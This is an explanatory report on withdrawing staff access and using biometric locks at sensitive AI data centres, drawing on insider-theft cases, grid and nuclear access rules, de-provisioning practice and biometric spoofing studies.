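Under Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, the average number of people in a queue equals the rate at which they join multiplied by the average time they spend in it. Here, a credential joins the queue when its holder's need for access ends and leaves when the last system stops accepting it.

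This example assumes an imaginary site with 600 departures a year, or about 1.64 a day, whose leavers divide in the same proportions as Homeland Security's. The audit did not give average delays, so the example assumes nine hours for the prompt group and ten days for the late one. It assumes two and a half years for the last group, supposing that a forgotten card works until it expires and that people leave, on average, about halfway through a card's five-year life.

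| Group | Share of leavers | Assumed mean delay | Live stale credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked on time | 51% | 9 hours | 0.3 |
| Revoked late | 22% | 10 days | 3.6 |
| Perhaps never revoked | 27% | 2.5 years | 405 |
| All leavers | 100% | 249 days | 409 |

The site would have about 409 live stale credentials at any time, nearly all from the last group. If it revoked every credential within a day, it would have fewer than two. Halving the delay for the late group would remove fewer than two, while moving one percentage point of leavers from the last group to the first would remove 15. A manager who wants to reduce the total should therefore look for forgotten credentials before trying to speed up the slow cases.

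The example also shows why the mean delay matters more here than the median. The site revokes just over half of its credentials within 18 hours, so its median delay could look respectable in a report, but its mean delay is more than eight months.

The figure of 409 depends heavily on the blank dates in the Homeland Security database. If only one in ten of the last group kept a working card, and the site cancelled the rest within hours, the total would fall to about 45. The formula also applies only to a site where departures and delays have been steady for years. In a new building, the number starts at zero and grows, with the last group adding at most 162 in the first year.

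Doors and accounts need separate calculations, because a person who leaves may hold several credentials that are revoked after different delays. In the immigration audit, about 16% of the sample kept network access for 22 days or more. As a rough lower bound, that group alone would leave nearly six accounts live at any time at the imaginary site, and more if many of them lasted well beyond 22 days.

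The count measures danger poorly because the formula weights every day of stale access equally. A retired clerk's forgotten badge might sit harmlessly in a drawer for two years, while a dismissed administrator who keeps a working account for one hour could destroy a great deal in that time and barely affect the average.

### An hour after dismissal

The case of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter shows how much the first hour after a dismissal can matter. The twin brothers worked for Opexus, a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. On 18 February 2025, Opexus dismissed both in an online meeting after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction.

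The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes what prosecutors alleged happened next. At about 4:50 p.m. the company cut off Sohaib's remote connection and disabled his Windows account. Five minutes later he tried to get in and failed. At about the same time, Muneeb connected and told his brother that he still had access. A minute later Muneeb locked other users out of a government database and ordered it deleted. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, many of them holding public-records requests and investigators' files. He also asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

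Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, which lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* describes the brothers deleting the databases over several hours, which is less precise than the timing in the indictment.

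Opexus acted quickly and correctly for one brother, so it evidently could have done the same for the other. In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company conceded that it had not handled the terminations "in an appropriate manner" and said it had retrained its human resources staff to follow its existing procedures. This suggests a mistake by the people carrying out the dismissal rather than a technical fault, though Opexus did not explain exactly what went wrong.

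The remote dismissals also left the employees with company equipment. At 6:22 that evening, the indictment alleges, Muneeb plugged a USB drive into his company laptop and copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Two days later he tried at least three times to get into a Homeland Security laptop. On 24 February, six days after losing his job, he drove to Texas with a PIV card issued by a government agency. Prosecutors listed the card among the things he took but did not allege there that it still opened any door.

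The hiring had also gone wrong. Opexus ran seven-year background checks, which for someone hired in October 2023 reach back only to 2016, and both brothers had pleaded guilty in June 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation. The company has since extended its standard check to ten years. A better check might have kept the brothers out, but any employer will sometimes have to dismiss a person who already holds powerful access. If that access is cut off only after the dismissal meeting, the person can still use it in the meantime, and even an 18-hour target for removing it is far too slow.

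### Weeks after resignation

Apple's July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and two former Apple employees concerns a much longer delay. One of the employees, Chang Liu, was an electrical engineer who left Apple on 22 January to join OpenAI. The allegations appear in Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026).

Apple normally collects a departing employee's badge and devices and disables their access to its network storage. It alleges that Liu did not respond to messages about returning his devices or attending an exit interview, and that he kept at least one work laptop. Around 9 February, 18 days after leaving, he allegedly found that he could still open Apple's confidential engineering files. Over the following weeks, according to the complaint, he downloaded dozens of them while developing hardware for OpenAI. Apple also accuses him of using the work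 computer of a colleague who had not yet left. That computer was already logged in to the network, so disabling Liu's own account would not have prevented this.

Apple says a rare, previously unknown authentication bug caused the lasting access, and that it fixed the bug quickly after discovering it. Its server logs showed a few other affected users, who do not appear to have opened or taken confidential files. If Apple is right, an organisation can follow its departure procedure and still leave a former employee with access because of a fault in the system that should cancel it. Apple discovered the access only through its own investigation.

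In its reply, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI did not deny that access had outlasted the job, but it gave a different reason. It argued that leftover access is common at Apple because the company manages accounts poorly when people leave, and that some former employees still have access to Apple files without wanting it or knowing about it. OpenAI also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help after his last day.

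One side selected the messages, but they give a rare view of an ordinary departure. On the morning after Liu's last day, a colleague who was copying his files wrote of finishing the transfer before pressing "the sad button in workday". Workday is personnel software, so the colleague was apparently waiting to record the departure until the handover was complete. Later that day the colleague decided to press the button anyway. Liu's iCloud account then stayed signed in on a laptop at Apple for about another week, with his agreement, so that the copying could continue. The messages suggest that friendly colleagues with work to finish can delay the first step of a revocation, but they don't explain how Liu could allegedly open Apple's network storage in February.

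By mid-October, no court had decided whether Apple's allegations were true. OpenAI had by then agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction barring use of the secrets (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). An injunction could limit what OpenAI does with any files it has, but engineers could still remember whatever they had read.

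## Rules and practice for withdrawing access at sensitive data centres

Some industries have fixed deadlines for cancelling people's access when they leave or for checking who still has it. No US law sets such deadlines for AI data centres in general, so most operators choose their own or accept them in a contract. Operators also need reliable ways to meet these deadlines.

### Deadlines in other industries

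The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the companies that run the electricity grid. Under NERC's *CIP-004-7*, the version now in force, a company must remove a person's ability to enter without an escort or log in remotely within 24 hours of a "termination action". It must cut off the person's access to protected information about its control systems by the end of the next calendar day. For the most critical systems, it must also close the person's remaining accounts and change any shared passwords they knew within 30 days.

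The short deadline covers ways of getting in, and the long one covers what a person could use once inside. This order is sensible because an account on an isolated machine is of little use to someone who can't reach the machine. But for up to a month, a former employee with help from a colleague could still use an old password.

When someone changes post, the company must withdraw their access by the end of the day after it decides they no longer need it. If the company never considers whether they still need the access, no deadline applies.

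Companies must keep evidence of compliance for three years, and NERC and its regional bodies can fine them. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against an unnamed utility, which the trade press identified as Duke Energy. The case covered 127 violations of the security standards, including failures in managing staff access, so the total is a poor guide to the fine for cancelling one person's access late. Enforcement also depends on companies' honesty. The *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies, tells companies to immediately report any new violation they find.

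The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a revised standard, NERC's *CIP-004-8*, in March 2026 (FERC (2026)). It will apply from 1 July 2028, though companies may adopt it early. It keeps the current deadlines and applies the one for remote login to some medium-impact systems that the current version leaves out. It still sets no deadline for withdrawing physical access at medium-impact sites without a routable connection (the kind internet traffic uses) to outside networks. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2024) explains that changing the locks at a remote site may require someone to travel there. An AI hall could also be cut off from outside networks, but it would normally have staff on site who could update a door the same day.

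US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require each nuclear plant to keep a list of the people who may enter each vital area unescorted. The manager who directs a person's work must re-approve that person's place on the list at least every 31 days, and only people who still need to enter may stay on it. The plant must also end the access of anyone who has spent more than 30 days in a row outside an approved access programme, and suspend the access of anyone whose periodic background checks are overdue. The regulations set no deadline in hours for cancelling a leaver's access.

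A nuclear plant that learns something damaging about a worker must also, on the same day, tell every other plant where that worker has access. The defence intelligence agencies had no such practice when they quietly barred contractors and left the contractors' records clean.

A looser rule, eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, covers some reactors licensed under newer regulations. Their operators must end a person's access "promptly" when it is no longer needed, and review access once a year. This gives a small plant more freedom, but an inspector who finds that a cancellation took a week has no fixed deadline to judge it against.

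In NIST's catalogue of security controls, PS-4 covers people who leave, PS-5 covers people who change post, and PE-2 covers the list of people who may enter a building. Each control has blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how soon to disable a leaver's access or how often to review the list. An organisation could therefore allow 30 days to disable a leaver's access and still comply with its own rule.

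The first version of the draft standard for SL5, the highest security level, does not fill in these blanks. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the controls on rating posts, screening staff and signing access agreements, but add nothing on termination or transfer. From PE-2 they take only the part about who may enter unescorted. They intend the remaining controls to come from existing high-security baselines. One of these, FedRAMP High, covers cloud services that hold sensitive federal data and sets a deadline in hours for withdrawing access after a termination. This makes the gap less serious, but a company that followed the draft alone would have no such deadline.

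| Rule | When a person leaves | When a person changes post | Routine check of who has access | Does it bind an AI data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid, CIP-004-7 | 24 hours for entry and remote login; 30 days for some other accounts and shared passwords | End of the day after the company decides the access is unnecessary | Every calendar quarter | No |
| Nuclear plants, main rule | No period in hours; 30 days at most outside an approved programme | Name comes off the list when the need ends | Every 31 days | No |
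| Nuclear plants, newer rule for some reactors | "Promptly" | "Promptly" | Every year | No |
| NIST controls PS-4, PS-5 and PE-2 | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Only through federal work or a contract |

The electricity standard applies to companies that generate, transmit or balance power, and a data centre is normally just their customer. ReliabilityFirst reports that NERC is revising its registration criteria and writing new standards for large users of power, including AI data centres, so this may change somewhat. But NERC is concerned with grid stability, so a registered data centre might only have to protect equipment that affects the grid, not the halls where the model weights are.

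The nuclear rules apply only within the plant's boundary, so they do not cover a data centre next door, even one that buys all the plant's electricity. NIST's controls bind federal agencies and the contractors that run systems for them. A private laboratory that does no government work can ignore these controls, although a customer or insurer may require them.

### What Congress has asked the Pentagon to write

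The US defence authorisation act for 2026 could bring some AI data centres under binding rules on physical security. The relevant provision is section 1513, which was section 1627 in the draft that GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarised. The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

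Section 1513 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI and machine-learning technology that the Pentagon acquires. The framework covers physical security as well as cybersecurity, according to the wording in Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025), and GovWin's summary of the draft mentions insider risks. The department must weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits. A companion provision, section 1512, requires a department-wide AI security policy covering risks such as unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

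The framework will apply to companies through their contracts. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the Pentagon must write it into its purchasing regulations and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its scheme for assessing contractors. It would then bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write the framework, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it yet, so data centres have no rules to follow under that section. It is not yet clear whether the framework will set a deadline for revoking access. A laboratory with both military and commercial customers might eventually apply the stricter rules to all its halls, to avoid running two systems.

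### Cancelling from the personnel record

An operator with thousands of staff can hardly meet any deadline for withdrawing access by sending paper forms between offices, so the personnel system usually starts the cancellation. When the human resources department enters a leaving date, the personnel system sends it to the identity system, which disables the person's accounts and removes the person from the door lists at the set hour. Each door controller then confirms that it has the new list, and the software lists any controller that has not replied so that someone can go and update it.

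In the asmag trade article *De-provisioning emerges as the weakest link in access lifecycle management*, Hanchul Kim, head of the access-control manufacturer Suprema, recommends automating these messages with a common standard called SCIM. Steve Bell of Gallagher Security, another manufacturer, argues in the same article that most failures come from late information and unclear responsibility rather than the technology. Both companies sell such systems, but the Energy Department's audit supports their claims, since Sandia, where the badge and personnel systems were linked, did much better than headquarters.

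Automation moves the weak point to the moment when somebody enters the leaving date, since a late entry delays every step that follows.

The site can create a record for each contractor missing from the personnel system, naming an employee as sponsor and giving an end date no later than the contract's. If the sponsor leaves, the system should require a new one; otherwise nobody will be responsible for noticing that the contractor has gone.

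When someone changes post, the personnel system records the new job title but doesn't show which of the old rooms the person still needs. The safest approach is to treat a transfer as a departure followed by a new appointment, so that all the old access ends and the new manager requests what the job requires. If the old team needs help for a few weeks, it can request access with an end date. The SL5 draft calls for new screening when someone moves to a more sensitive role, but someone who moves to a less sensitive one may keep access that the new job doesn't justify.

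Linking the main systems also does not revoke a leaver's access to a door that everyone opens with the same PIN. The only way to do that is to change the PIN for the whole team.

A 2026 survey suggests that many organisations overestimate how well they withdraw access. HID, which makes access cards and readers, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passwordless sign-in, surveyed 500 security professionals. *Complex, Siloed Physical–Digital Identity Management Creates Fragile Security Posture*, an article in the security association ASIS's magazine *Security Management*, reports that nearly 95% said they could revoke all of a leaver's physical and digital access within 24 hours. Yet 35% had experienced delays or failures in doing so during the past two years, and 22% had seen unauthorised access through credentials that nobody had revoked or that no longer had an owner.

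The first two figures imply that at least about 30% of respondents both said they could meet the 24-hour target and reported a recent delay or failure. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because a process can work for most leavers and miss a few. Fifty-nine percent of the organisations ran at least three separate credential systems, so a cancellation could fail at several points.

The survey's sponsors have a commercial interest in these results, because they promote products and standards that combine door and computer credentials. The respondents also reported on their own organisations, and a company that doesn't look for stale credentials will report few incidents involving them. The figures suggest that failures are common among businesses, but they are weaker evidence of the failure rate in data centres.

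### Access that expires

With a second technique, access ends even if everyone forgets to withdraw it. An employee who needs access to a room requests it, giving a reason and proposing an end date. The person responsible for the room approves the request, and the system sends the authorisation and end date to the door controller. Shortly before that date, the system warns the employee and the manager. If nobody renews the access, the door stops opening for the employee.

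An end date on a credential stops access even when no one reports a departure. It also works at a door that has lost its network connection, if the controller stores the date and keeps the right time.

The imaginary site in the earlier estimate gained 162 forgotten credentials a year and had about 405 live at any time. If access expired every 90 days, a forgotten credential would last about 45 days on average, since people leave at every point in the cycle, and the site would have about 20 of these live at any time. A 31-day cycle would leave about seven, and a yearly cycle about 81.

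Those figures assume that nobody renews a leaver's access by mistake. If managers wrongly renewed half of the forgotten credentials at each 90-day deadline, these credentials would last 90 days longer on average, and their number would rise from 20 to about 60. Automatic renewal would remove the benefit.

When access expires after a short period, managers who get renewal requests every week soon approve them without reading them. An engineer whose access has lapsed may also be locked out during an emergency at night. A site can reduce both problems by setting long periods for offices and short ones for rooms that hold the model weights, and by having guards admit an engineer under escort until someone renews the access.

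Expiry dates do little to stop a person who becomes dangerous before their access runs out. If a company dismisses someone ten days into a 90-day grant, that person would still have 80 days of access, so the company also needs a way to cancel access immediately.

### Reviews by the owner of the room

The operator periodically reviews access to find mistakes that the other methods missed. The operator first extracts a list of the people the door will actually admit, preferably from the controllers. The owner of the room, usually the manager responsible for the work done there, then decides whether each person still needs to enter. Security staff remove the rejected names, and someone other than the owner later checks that those credentials no longer work.

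What an access review catches depends heavily on the list it uses for comparison. The electricity standard's quarterly check compares the people who have access with the records that authorise it. This exposes a badge that nobody approved, but it misses a leaver whose authorisation was never closed, because the name is on both lists. A separate review, at least every 15 months, covers whether account privileges are still necessary. Under the nuclear rule, the manager who assigns a person's work must say whether that person still needs access.

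The gap between checks can also be longer than expected. A company that must check once in each calendar quarter may check on 1 January and then not until 30 June, almost six months later. The nuclear limit of 31 days does not allow a gap that long.

The most common weakness in access reviews is that reviewers approve every name. An owner who has approved thousands of names over several years without rejecting one is probably not reading the lists. A manager with an hour to check 300 names has little reason to question any of them, because removing the wrong person causes an immediate complaint and keeping the wrong person usually doesn't. Owners also may not recognise the employees of a cleaning or cooling contractor. Operators can help by keeping the lists short and showing each person's employer, sponsor and last entry. They can also remove anyone who hasn't used a door for some months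 unless the owner gives a reason to keep the access.

### Cancelling before the conversation

When a company dismisses someone who could do serious damage, even an hour is too long to wait, as the Akhter case showed. The safer order is to cancel first and tell the person afterwards:

1. A small group from management, human resources, legal and security agrees on the time of the meeting.
2. Security staff list everything the person can use, including badges, accounts, shared passwords, company devices and sessions that are already open.
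3. As the meeting begins, they cancel all of it together, and a colleague checks that the cancellations have worked.
4. The manager gives the person the news, and someone collects the badge and devices and accompanies the person out.

The list in step 2 has to be complete, because a single overlooked account can be enough to let a dismissed person back in. If staff cancel the badge in the morning before an afternoon dismissal meeting, the person may learn of the dismissal from a locked door while an overlooked login still works. When the person being dismissed is the system administrator who normally cancels access, someone else has to do it.

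Mass redundancies make it harder to withdraw access. Doelling (2025), in *The Security Risk No One Talks About During Layoffs*, describes technical staff who receive hundreds of names and have only hours or minutes to cancel those employees' access. Doelling works for JumpCloud, which sells software for doing this. Doelling also claims that nearly 90% of former employees keep access to sensitive systems, but gives no source, and the government audits found much lower shares.

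A company can't use this method on someone who resigns without warning, because that person chooses when to leave and may have copied files beforehand. The company can suspend access as soon as it has serious grounds for concern, before deciding whether to dismiss the person. The SL5 draft includes this in its insider-threat programme.

Suspending access before a review can be unfair to someone who has done nothing wrong. The main nuclear rule offers a workable compromise. A plant that ends a worker's access for cause must explain why and allow an impartial internal review, but the worker stays out until the review is over. If the plant suspends someone only because its own paperwork is late, it must not record the suspension as a denial of access.

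### What cloud operators promise and auditors can check

Much AI computing takes place in data centres owned by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all publish general descriptions of their physical security. Amazon says it grants access to particular areas, for a stated business reason and a limited time. It removes access automatically when the person's record in its personnel system ends, and also when the approved period runs out, even if the person still works there. Microsoft also asks for a business justification, limits entry to the areas the work requires and lets the permission expire. Google's description concentrates on entry. It uses badges and biometrics to control access to the computing floor, and says fewer than 1% of its employees will ever enter one of its data centres.

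Amazon and Microsoft describe expiring access as normal practice, and Amazon says a change in the personnel record also triggers withdrawal. These are sound designs, but the companies' descriptions don't show that the controls worked for everyone who left. A cloud operator's personnel system also covers only its own staff, so if an AI laboratory rents a hall and dismisses an engineer who has access to it, the laboratory has to tell the operator.

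Independent auditors can test some of these promises. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, a common type, an accounting firm examines whether a company's controls operated over a period, often six months to a year. The auditor can sample leavers and compare when each person's job ended with when their door access ended. The auditor can also check that reviews took place and that staff removed the names that reviewers rejected.

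Such a test mostly measures a company against its own controls. If the company's rule allows five days, a cancellation on the fourth day passes. The sample comes from a list of leavers, so it misses contractors who never had a personnel record. Signed review forms show that a manager approved the names, but not that the manager considered them carefully. An auditor could learn more by comparing the lists held in the door controllers with the payroll and contractors' staff lists, and by trying a few cancelled badges at the doors.

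The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing protocols to assess and audit AI companies and systems seventh among their most important priorities. Several of the paper's authors disclosed that they work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

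## How a biometric lock recognises a person and when it is deceived

Scanning a valid badge shows only that the badge is at the door. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing AI trade secrets. They alleged that in December 2023 he let another employee scan his badge at the entrance to a Google building, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Ding was in China at the time, and the scan made it look as though he was working at his US office. Prosecutors said he had asked a former intern of his to do it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

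A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* describes evidence that he uploaded more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge then sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).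 The badge scan was not one of the charges, so the jury did not have to decide whether it happened.

A fingerprint reader at that entrance would probably have prevented the alleged scan, since Ding was in China. It would not have stopped the copying, which he did over Google's network using the access his job gave him. Bloomberg Government reports that Google locked him out of the network in late 2023 after learning that he had presented his start-up to investors in China.

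Biometrics address the narrower problem of borrowed badges. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border and police databases, describes them as harder to guess, share, misplace or forge than passwords and identity cards. They are also less exact, because a biometric reader has to assess how similar two measurements are.

### From the sensor to the decision

Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025), a study by the EU's police agency, sets out the general scheme, which most biometric systems follow whatever part of the body they use. At a door it works like this:

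1. **Capture.** The sensor records an image of the finger, face, iris or hand.
2. **Feature extraction.** Software reduces the image to the details that distinguish people. In a fingerprint these are mainly the minutiae, the points where a skin ridge ends or splits in two, and the software notes the position and direction of each.
3. **Comparison.** The software compares these features with a biometric template, the numerical summary that the operator stored when the person enrolled, and calculates a similarity score.
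4. **Threshold.** The software checks the score against a minimum that the operator or manufacturer has chosen.
5. **Decision.** If the score reaches the threshold, the system declares a match and checks the person's authorisation, as it would with a badge.

A PIN is either right or wrong, but two readings of the same finger always differ slightly. The person may press harder one day, have dry skin, or place the finger at a different angle. The threshold for a match has to be low enough to allow for this and high enough to exclude other people.

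### Two errors and one threshold

A biometric lock can make two opposite mistakes. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two readings of one person that it wrongly rejects. For a threshold *t*:

**false match rate = probability that the score is *t* or more, when the two people differ**

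**false non-match rate = probability that the score is below *t*, when the person is the same**

Raising *t* lowers the first rate and raises the second. An operator can improve both at once only with a better sensor, better software or more careful enrolment.

The table shows the trade-off for an imaginary site where 2,000 people each pass a biometric door four times a day, making 8,000 legitimate attempts. The error rates are invented, but they follow the same pattern as real ones.

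| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Staff wrongly refused each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 40 |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 80 |
| High | 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 240 |

Most people whom the lock refuses will get in on a second try, so the high setting causes more irritation than lost work. But each of the 240 refusals a day is also an opportunity for a guard to let someone in without a proper check. A site might reasonably choose the low setting for its offices and the high one for the hall where the model weights are. Retries also help impostors, so operators usually limit the number of attempts. At the medium setting, someone who makes three attempts is up to three times as likely to get in as someone who makes one.

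A lock's actual false match rate may differ from the rate selected in its settings. The US Department of Homeland Security tested software that matches a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, and most of the systems had trouble setting a threshold to achieve a target false match rate, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. An operator can check the rate on its own staff by comparing their templates with one another. Two thousand people make almost two million pairs, so a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 200 pairs of colleagues whom the lock cannot tell apart.

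### Checking one person or searching the whole list

Some biometric doors require a badge or PIN first. The system uses it to look up one person's template and compares the finger with that template alone. This is called verification, or one-to-one matching. Other doors require only a finger or face, which the system compares with the templates of everyone enrolled. This is called identification, or one-to-many matching. People like it because they have nothing to carry, but it gives a stranger far more chances of being matched by mistake.

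Suppose the false match rate is *f*. The chance that a stranger does not match one particular template is 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent of one another, the chance that the stranger matches none of *N* templates is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one false match is whatever remains:

**chance of a false match somewhere in the list = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N***

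With *f* at 1 in 10,000 and 2,000 people enrolled, a stranger has about an 18% chance of being wrongly matched to one of them. If people must first present a card, the lock compares them only with the cardholder's record, and the chance falls to 0.01%. The stranger would also need a working card.

At the low threshold in the table, a stranger would match somebody in the list about 86% of the time, and at the high threshold about 2% of the time. To make the search as safe as the check against a card, the operator would need a false match rate of about 1 in 20 million. A false match can also happen when the person at the door is an employee, in which case the door opens and the log names a colleague who was not there.

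The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, which is not true of people's features. Face recognition software, for instance, tends to confuse people of the same sex, age group and ethnic origin more often than people who differ in these respects. Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is 1 in 10,000 for 1,800 of the 2,000 people on the list and 1 in 1,000 for the 200 who resemble the stranger. The chance of a false match then rises from 18% to about 32%.

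Some visitors may also match unusually many people. If false matches cluster on a few such visitors, most strangers are less likely to be falsely matched than the formula suggests, and a few are much more likely. Europol cites research in which synthetic fingerprints matched a large number of people enrolled in fingerprint systems of a kind common in smartphones. An attacker will look for such exceptions, so the average can understate the risk of a deliberate attack.

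### Fingerprint, face, iris and hand

The best-known public tests cannot be used to rank the four kinds of reader by error rate. NIST evaluates fingerprint, face and iris software in separate programmes, on different collections of images and for different tasks. A buyer can use the results to compare two suppliers of face software but not to decide between face and iris. The tests also mostly run software on stored images, whereas a door reader has to get a good image from someone in a hurry. Hand readers have received little recent public testing of any kind.

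The practical differences are clearer.

| Reader | What it measures | Advantages at a door | Drawbacks at a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Points where ridges end or split | Small and cheap; a long record of use | Manual work and injuries wear the ridges; gloves get in the way; people leave prints on what they touch |
| Face | Landmarks in the central part of the face | No contact; a guard can check the same feature | Anyone can see and photograph a face; poor light lowers accuracy; identical twins may match |
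| Iris | Texture of the coloured ring round the pupil, usually in near-infrared light | No contact; works with gloves | The person has to place the eye correctly; patterned contact lenses interfere |
| Hand | Lengths and widths of the hand and fingers, or in some models the veins | Shape readers cope with worn or dirty skin | Hand shape varies too little between people for searching a long list |

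Hand-shape readers suit doors where a card or PIN has already identified the person. A reader that has to search a long list of people needs a more distinctive feature, such as the iris or several fingerprints together. Fingerprint readers are inconvenient for technicians who wear gloves all day, and people tend to prop open doors that are inconvenient to use.

None of these features is as secret as a PIN should be, and a person cannot change a finger after someone has copied it. The lock's security therefore depends less on how secret each feature is than on whether the reader can distinguish a living person from a copy.

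### Presentation attacks

A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive a biometric sensor with an artefact, such as a printed photograph, an image on a screen, a mask, a copied fingerprint, or an artificial finger or eye. Some people also use the term for attempts that rely on altered physical features. Artefacts vary greatly in cost and in the skill they require.

An attacker may try to impersonate someone else or to conceal their own identity. Europol gives both equal weight, since the police often look for people who are hiding. For a lock, impersonation is the main danger, because anyone the lock fails to recognise stays outside. Concealment matters only if the site also compares faces at the door with a list of people it has barred.

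Presentation attacks take place in front of the sensor. In an injection attack, which is a computer security problem, the attacker feeds recorded or artificial data into the system behind the sensor. Someone who tampers with enrolment or the stored templates doesn't have to deceive the sensor.

Europol's study is the broadest recent survey of presentation attacks by a public body. Its Innovation Lab reviewed the scientific literature on fingerprints, faces, irises and voices and consulted academic specialists, but it ran no tests of its own. According to the literature it reviewed, printed photographs have deceived face recognition in at least 96% of attempts when the camera had no means of detecting an attack. That is a good reason not to put such a camera on a door, but the figure is of little use to a buyer judging a reader that can detect attacks.

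The study stresses that researchers have shown most of these weaknesses only in the laboratory. Its real-world fingerprint cases come from border control. In 2009, women whom Japan had ordered to leave tried to return with covered or surgically altered fingerprints, and the illegal services that disguised the prints charged about $9,000 on average. Travellers will evidently pay such sums and even undergo surgery when they have enough to gain, and a state that wants model weights has much more money to spend.

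Nobody knows how often such attacks succeed at building doors. According to Biometric Update, Europol found that there is no unified system for reporting attacks on biometric systems, and that police forces record them under different codes. A successful attack also leaves an ordinary log entry under a real employee's name. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the attacks are rare.

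### How detectors work and how testers score them

Designers can add attack detection, often called liveness detection, to the hardware or to the software. Extra hardware lets the reader measure things that an ordinary image does not capture, such as temperature or signs of blood flow. Software checks the sensor's existing image for traces of a copy, for example in the texture of the skin. Active systems require the person to do something, while passive ones work without any cooperation.

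The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the main measures of how well detection works:

- The **attack presentation classification error rate** (APCER) is the share of attacks with one kind of artefact that the detector wrongly passes as genuine.
- The **bona fide presentation classification error rate** (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it wrongly flags as attacks.
- The **impostor attack presentation accept rate** (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attempts that the complete system accepts, for whichever kind of artefact works best.

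Testers calculate the first measure separately for each kind of artefact because an average across kinds can obscure a serious weakness. Suppose a detector stops every attack of nine kinds but misses 80% of attacks of a tenth kind. If testers used all ten equally often, the average miss rate would be only 8%, but an attacker who knew about the tenth kind would succeed four times out of five.

The third measure matters most to someone buying a lock, because an artefact has to both get past the detector and resemble the right person. If the detector misses 5% of attacks of some kind, and the comparison software matches 60% of those, the complete system accepts 3% of the attacks. Testing the detector alone would overstate the danger in this case. But a detector can also do well when tested alone and still let through the copies that match best. ASVspoof, a series of tests for voice systems,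 therefore scores detection and recognition together.

A detector with a measured miss rate of 0% may still miss some attacks. If it stops all 300 attacks of one kind in a test, its true miss rate for that kind may still be up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test also covers only the artefacts that the laboratory made. Under the ISO approach, laboratories include some kinds that the manufacturer did not know about in advance, but Europol acknowledges that no evaluation can cover every possible attack.

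### What the independent tests found

The most informative recent figures come from the Department of Homeland Security, which has twice had the Maryland Test Facility measure how well commercial systems detect false faces. Both rounds tested remote identity checks, in which people hold up their own smartphones.

In the first round, the department chose six active and 15 passive systems and set a benchmark of missing fewer than 3% of attacks, according to Biometric Update. Facephi, one of the participating companies, describes three classes of attack, from prints and screens up to sophisticated attacks that require special hardware and a large investment. Biometric Update reported that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks using screens and printouts, which are about the simplest there are, but one system missed 88%. Error rates also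 varied significantly with the phone model.

The second round, the final phase of the department's Remote Identity Validation Rally, tested six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the active systems met the department's minimum standard for missed attacks, but only one of the passive systems did.

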